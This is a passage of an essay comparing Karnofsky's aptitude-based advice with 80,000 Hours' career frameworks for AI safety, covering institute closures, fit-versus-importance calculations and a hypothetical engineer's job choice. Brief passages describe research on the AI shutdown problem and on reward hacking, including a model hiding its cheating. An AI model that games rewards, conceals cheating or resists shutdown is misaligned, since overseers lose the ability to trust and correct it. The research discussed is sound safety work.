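Two of the academic institutes that Karnofsky recommended or used as examples have closed. He had suggested that people who wanted to look for neglected but crucial questions try to get a job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the university's Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Karnofsky had named Hilary Greaves, a philosopher there, as an example of a useful academic and described the institute as combining research with efforts to raise the profile of longtermist ideas.

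The closures support his general warning about plans with a single endpoint, even though he thought it mattered least in this kind of career. Someone who spent four years preparing for a job at either institute would have found that the job no longer existed. The skills were easier to keep than the jobs, and economists who had trained in the Global Priorities Institute's pre-PhD programme went on to universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

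CHAI is still active and, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to this year's meeting, compared with more than 200 attendees in 2023. But when Karnofsky listed employers with many openings in 2024, they included AI companies, a government institute and a nonprofit, and the best-resourced alignment teams are now at the companies. Job listings understate the role of universities because professors recruit mostly through PhD admissions.

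Academics can do some alignment research without a company's models or computing power. Elliott Thornley, for example, worked on the shutdown problem as a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute. The problem is to design a capable agent that will let people switch it off and won't try to influence whether they do. Thornley proposed an agent that has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. Such an agent would choose the better of two futures in which it runs until Tuesday, but it would not prefer running until Friday to running until Tuesday, so it would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. He and his colleagues then trained simple agents this way in small simulated worlds, which takes little computing power. The Go attack was also possible at a university because strong Go programs are free to download.

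Such results may not hold for much more capable systems. Karnofsky compared research on today's weaker AI to testing medicines only on mice, because the systems may be too simple to show the behaviour that matters. Academics have this problem more than the labs do. They can look inside open models, but companies keep their strongest models private and decide how much outsiders may test them. Universities are a good place for alignment work if it depends mostly on new ideas about what goals an AI system should have, as CHAI's work on assistance games assumes. But academics will need a company's cooperation or a job there if it depends mostly on repeated experiments with the strongest models.

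### When a field's standards change

An academic career can quickly become less predictable, as mathematics shows. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs conducted in September and early October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and its organisers call it an informal temperature check. It covered mathematics and neighbouring fields such as statistics and theoretical computer science, so it does not show how young AI researchers see their prospects.

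Some respondents no longer knew what hiring committees would reward. One worried that jobs would require dozens of papers that their authors did not fully understand. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), writing from MIT's mathematics department in *Mathematics of the Future*, want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive. If departments agree, students who followed Karnofsky's advice and built an impressive publication record may find it counts for less than they expected.

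One respondent was considering moving into AI safety if they became worried enough about the risk and thought they could make a difference. Another planned to continue with mathematics for now but be ready to change careers, which is close to what Karnofsky recommended to people whose skills had no direct use yet.

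## How the advice compares with 80,000 Hours' career paths

Around 2021, 80,000 Hours asked readers to start with the problem they wanted to solve. In its *These are the world's highest impact career paths*, readers first choose two to four pressing global problems. They then identify what is holding back progress on each, look for careers that would help, and focus on those that fit them best. Finally, they quantify the impact of their top options and start again if nothing suitable remains. The 80,000 Hours Key Ideas page followed much the same order, with global problems near the top and planning around personal strengths at the end.

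80,000 Hours recommended five broad categories of work: research, government and policy, effective nonprofits, using an unusual strength where a problem needs it, and earning money to donate if nothing else suited. It thought almost every graduate would find a good option among them. It most favoured ten "priority paths", such as AI safety research, AI policy and operations management, but warned that these were extremely competitive.

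80,000 Hours asked six advisers in 2020 which careers outside its priority paths people undervalued. *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020) lists their suggestions, which included becoming a historian of large societal trends, a specialist on Russia or India, or a personal assistant to someone doing very valuable work. 80,000 Hours thought some of these careers would usually do less good than a priority path for someone who could succeed equally in both, but could still be the best choice for people they suited.

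80,000 Hours had also promoted career capital from the beginning, because many new graduates were asking how to do the most good within that year. Some readers took this advice too far, for example by turning down AI safety jobs to go into consulting.

### The alignment researcher review

Todd (2021), in *AI Safety researcher career review*, described one of the priority paths, which aimed at a job at a top AI safety research centre and eventually a position leading research there. The first step was usually a PhD in machine learning. To judge their chances, readers could ask whether they might get into a top-five graduate school in the subject, which Todd called a good test but not a requirement. He also asked whether they were convinced that AI safety mattered, had worked as engineers at competitive companies, or had research questions they couldn't resist pursuing.

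The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum is dated 23 November 2021, five months after Karnofsky's essay. But it links to a guide that seems to have come out in 2022, so at least part of the text was probably written later. The top-five test could be from the original text or a later version.

Todd didn't think everyone needed a PhD, since engineers could take a master's degree or train in industry. One of his examples, Daniel Ziegler, left a PhD at Stanford and got a job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation. Another, Catherine Olsson, was also Karnofsky's example of software engineering. Her career illustrates both a path in 80,000 Hours' framework and an aptitude in Karnofsky's, so the two frameworks probably differ more in how people choose careers than in which careers they end up in.

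### What people ask first and what they learn

Someone who follows the review first asks whether AI safety is the right problem, then whether they could get one of its best jobs. Karnofsky starts with the jobs a person could take now. When callers told him what they wanted to be in ten years, he would reply, "Let's not talk about that." He asked which jobs they were considering, what they had enjoyed and done well, and what they would be doing every day.

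Wiblin suspected that fewer people would use the idea of aptitudes because it is more abstract than a job or a career path. Most 80,000 Hours users wanted very concrete advice, ideally the name of a specific job or, failing that, a career path.

The two methods also give people different feedback. A student who applies to the top five graduate schools gets a clear answer, but a rejection doesn't tell them what else to try. An engineer who follows Karnofsky gets reviews and promotions every year, but Karnofsky accepted that these are evidence of fit for engineering, not for a cause. Todd's question about research ideas is more useful for someone who wants to know whether they would be good at alignment research, because it is closer to the research itself.

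When people got no job offer, 80,000 Hours' process sent them back to choosing a problem to work on, or to earning money to donate. Karnofsky wanted them to keep the skill, help other longtermists and stay ready to switch.

### Whether fit matters more than the role

Karnofsky thought that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them." He expected someone outstanding at any of his nine aptitudes to do far more good than someone struggling in a job that looked more important. On the podcast he said that employers want incredible people far more than great ones, and great people far more than good ones.

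He drew two rules from this. The first is to do what you will succeed at or, more formally, to choose the aptitude in which the fewest people are more in demand than you. By itself, this rule favours tiny fields because they have few competitors, so it only makes sense for aptitudes that are already likely to be useful. The second is to take your intuitions and feelings seriously. He thought people learned faster when they followed their curiosity, and that most good careers involved many experiments and changes of course, though he didn't think intuitions were usually correct.

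The claim about variation compares different people, but someone choosing a career needs to compare how well they themselves would do in each option. Even if the best engineers achieve a hundred times as much as average ones, a person who would make an excellent engineer would often make a good researcher too, so their own results might differ much less between the two careers.

Karnofsky's 2013 formula multiplies a person's effectiveness (E) by the good each unit of effectiveness does (S). It shows when personal fit should decide the choice between career paths. The numbers below are invented.

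| Invented case | Safety job (S × E) | Other job (S × E) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs useful, large difference in fit | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 10 = 20 | Other job |
| Both jobs useful, small difference in fit | 3 × 8 = 24 | 2 × 10 = 20 | Safety job |
| Other job does little good, large difference in fit | 20 × 2 = 40 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Safety job |
| As above, with a more cautious estimate of S | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Other job |

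Fit determines which job is better when the person's E differs between the two jobs by a larger factor than S does. In the first case, the person would be five times better at the other job, while the safety job is only one and a half times as valuable per unit of effectiveness. In the last case, someone first estimates that the safety job is twenty times as valuable, then lowers this to four because such estimates tend to be exaggerated.

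Karnofsky's argument depends on that kind of caution, though he allowed that the predictable differences between causes might be nearly as large as the differences in how good a person would be at the work.

*(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a post aimed at effective altruists, defends the opposite rule, that people should pick the most important work unless they have good reason to think that differences in fit outweigh the large differences in importance. In a later note, the author stood by this reasoning but had come to see governance as more tractable and alignment research as less so. Karnofsky distrusted his own estimates because he expected them, too, to change quickly with the state of the world.

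Wiblin worried about people who aren't exceptional at anything. Such a person might be able to do a good job on something important, but read Karnofsky and focus on whatever they were best at instead, ending up with neither an important job nor the benefits of being a star. Karnofsky said this worried him a little, but thought his advice "scales down okay" because being good is still better than being okay. He also said that he was only comparing aptitudes on his list, and that he would usually rather have a good person in one than an okay person in another.

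This answers Wiblin for people choosing among the nine aptitudes. But if most of the rewards go to top performers, as Karnofsky believes, the difference between good and okay performance is fairly small, and the choice of role matters more for most people than for top performers.

Karnofsky disagreed with 80,000 Hours mostly about the early years of a career. He would recommend AI research over basketball in almost every real case, though he would tell someone to play basketball if they would be the NBA's most valuable player but would barely finish a PhD in AI. When someone has two exciting job offers, he advises taking the one in AI, even if the other is somewhat more exciting. He said he probably sounds "a lot more like you guys" at 80,000 Hours when he tells people who have stopped growing to move into AI.

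Neither Karnofsky nor Wiblin could point to careers that settled their disagreement. Karnofsky felt that nearly everyone he admired had followed his approach. Wiblin knew many people who had done well after choosing a job for its impact early on, but all those he could think of had also expected to flourish in it, so their careers fit both methods.

### One engineer with two offers

Suppose that in 2021 an engineer named Ruth has spent two years at an ordinary web company. An AI safety nonprofit offers her a job building tests for language models. She would be its only engineer, with nobody to learn from, and the work sounds dull to her. A fast-growing cloud computing company also offers her a job, on a strong team that runs programs across thousands of machines, and she is excited about it.

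Following 80,000 Hours' process, Ruth chooses AI as her problem, decides that safety research needs more people, and sees that the nonprofit job is on a priority path. She then considers her fit, which is mediocre, and estimates the impact of each offer, including the career capital she would gain. She will probably lean towards the nonprofit, but her estimates could favour either job.

Karnofsky would tell Ruth to join the cloud company. On the podcast he said that someone whose only opening in AI was unexciting and would teach them little should take a job where they could learn and grow. Ruth would check her progress each year and look for work in AI once she stopped improving. If the nonprofit had excellent engineers and she liked the work, he would recommend it instead, and the two methods would lead to the same choice.

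In the first version, the right answer depends on what Ruth does later. The cloud company would give her experience with distributed systems, which Jones had trouble finding in applicants to Anthropic. But she may get used to the salary and never leave.

### How 80,000 Hours moved towards Karnofsky

A commenter on Karnofsky's essay asked how far 80,000 Hours disagreed with him. A staff member replied that they agreed with the vast majority of what he said about which talents were most useful, and found it hard to separate real disagreements from differences of emphasis. They thought Karnofsky put more weight on fit. They also admitted that 80,000 Hours' five categories were too broad and often overshadowed by its priority paths. They could see the organization adapting some of his more specific material.

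80,000 Hours' *Starter Guide* (2022) summarised its advice as getting good at something that lets you contribute to neglected global problems. In 2023 the organisation launched a series on eight sets of skills, and credited Karnofsky's essay and discussions with him as part of the inspiration. Five of the eight closely match his aptitudes: policy, organisation-building, research, communication and software. 80,000 Hours had once had to correct readers who put too much weight on career capital, but it explained that many had since come to underrate it and were choosing jobs for their immediate impact.

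80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference* is now very close to Karnofsky's claim about variation. 80,000 Hours thinks the skills it lists probably differ little in usefulness, while a person's fit for them may differ a lot, so readers should choose mainly by fit. It advises readers who see no opportunity to help yet to save money and prepare psychologically for a big change, much as Karnofsky suggested. It uses Arnold Schwarzenegger, who went from bodybuilding to films to being governor of California, to show that success in almost any field can be useful, though very few bodybuilders follow a path like his.

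80,000 Hours more strongly encourages experienced people to retrain than Karnofsky did. It warns that a banker who looks only for socially useful banking jobs may overlook policy or organisation-building, and says that spending a couple of years learning a much more useful skill can be well worth it.

80,000 Hours also has more specific tests for alignment work than it used to. Its *AI safety technical research*, parts of which date from 2023, tells strong software engineers that they could apply now for jobs running experiments, even without a background in machine learning. The graduate-school test now refers to the top ten programmes and applies to people who hope to lead research. Another test comes from Google DeepMind, which said it would probably want to interview engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. An engineer can try this in their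 spare time, and will learn more about their fit for alignment work than they would from a promotion at a web company.

80,000 Hours and Karnofsky still differ in some ways. The 2026 menu of career reviews from 80,000 Hours lists AI-focused careers first, so readers still get a strong view about which problem to choose. 80,000 Hours' *Career guide* also warns against "going with your gut" to find out what you are best at, whereas Karnofsky wanted people to trust their instincts about what to try next. In practice, both recommend making a guess and testing it.

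80,000 Hours' later agreement with Karnofsky is weak evidence that his advice is right, since the organization had drawn on his ideas and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.

### Safety jobs that also build skills

In 2021, Karnofsky preferred aptitudes to causes partly because there were few direct jobs and people in them got little useful feedback. By the interview that 80,000 Hours published in October 2025, he thought both had changed. Alignment research had once been almost entirely theoretical, and at Open Philanthropy he could often only give his opinion on whether someone had done well. Now people could join an organisation, get a manager and a clear task, and find out whether their work had succeeded.

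One of his examples was reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. A team can tell the model during training that this is fine, then tell it in real use that it is not. The team hopes that training will then no longer reinforce cheating against people's wishes. It can measure whether the model cheats less afterwards, though the model may only have become better at hiding the cheating.

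Work like this weakens the case for building skills elsewhere first. An engineer on a well-run safety team can get the same regular feedback as one at a technology company, while also learning about the problem and meeting the people who work on it.

Karnofsky's advice on choosing a job also sounded more like 80,000 Hours' than it had in 2021. He would start with options that could each plausibly be the best for impact, and only then choose by fit. He called it "insane" for people who cared about AI safety not to have at least looked for a job in it, though he didn't promise they would find one. He thought AI was probably the most important problem to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, partly because any given project might turn out to do harm. He thought someone who would be miserable in AI and happy elsewhere should give that a lot of weight.

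### Building skills when time may be short

Todd's book *80,000 Hours* came out in a fully rewritten edition on 26 May 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode from the same day, he explained its framework for comparing jobs. Readers consider a job's impact, its career capital, their personal fit, their job satisfaction and other personal goals, and how much the job would teach them about which careers suit them. Todd gives less weight to career capital and exploration when time is short, because people have fewer years to use what they gain.

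He plans for three scenarios. AI companies might automate their own research within about one to four years, very powerful AI might take until the 2030s, or progress might stall for longer, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely. He asks when a person's work would do the most good, rather than treating the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, as a deadline. The best time could be just before AGI, just after it, or ten or fifteen years later if change is slow. He thinks everyone should plan for at least five or ten years.

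Todd estimated that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive will make up for the lost year in roughly four or five years, so the training is worth doing even with a five-year horizon. His estimate is slightly too low if they do nothing useful while training. Over T years, including the year of training, they produce 1.2 × (T − 1) years' worth of work, compared with T for someone who doesn't train, so they break even after six years. They break even after three years if the gain is 50%, and after two if their productivity doubles. Todd thinks people can often gain much more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy, and for them his conclusion holds.

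A PhD is harder to justify this way. If a five-year PhD doubled a person's productivity but they produced nothing useful during it, they would break even ten years after starting. Students who do alignment research during their PhD would break even sooner. When 80,000 Hours launched its skills series in 2023, it said that the decision to do a machine learning PhD didn't depend much on how soon advanced AI would arrive. That August, a commenter on Todd's older review quoted Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team and doubted that people starting a PhD had much time left. He told them to go and work on the problem. If advanced AI is five to ten years away, 80,000 Hours' position is hard to defend for anyone whose PhD would not include useful research.

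Ruth could do a similar calculation if she had her two offers today. Suppose she spent two years at the cloud company, doing no safety work, and then moved to a safety job. With a ten-year horizon, those two years would have to make her more than 25% better at safety work than if she had gone straight to the nonprofit. With a five-year horizon, the figure rises to 67%. She might well gain that much, since the nonprofit would teach her so little. But she would also risk finding that no safety team wants her in two years, or that AI agents have taken over the skills she went to learn. If Karnofsky is right about how many safety jobs now exist, she should first look for a third offer, from a safety team with engineers she can learn from.
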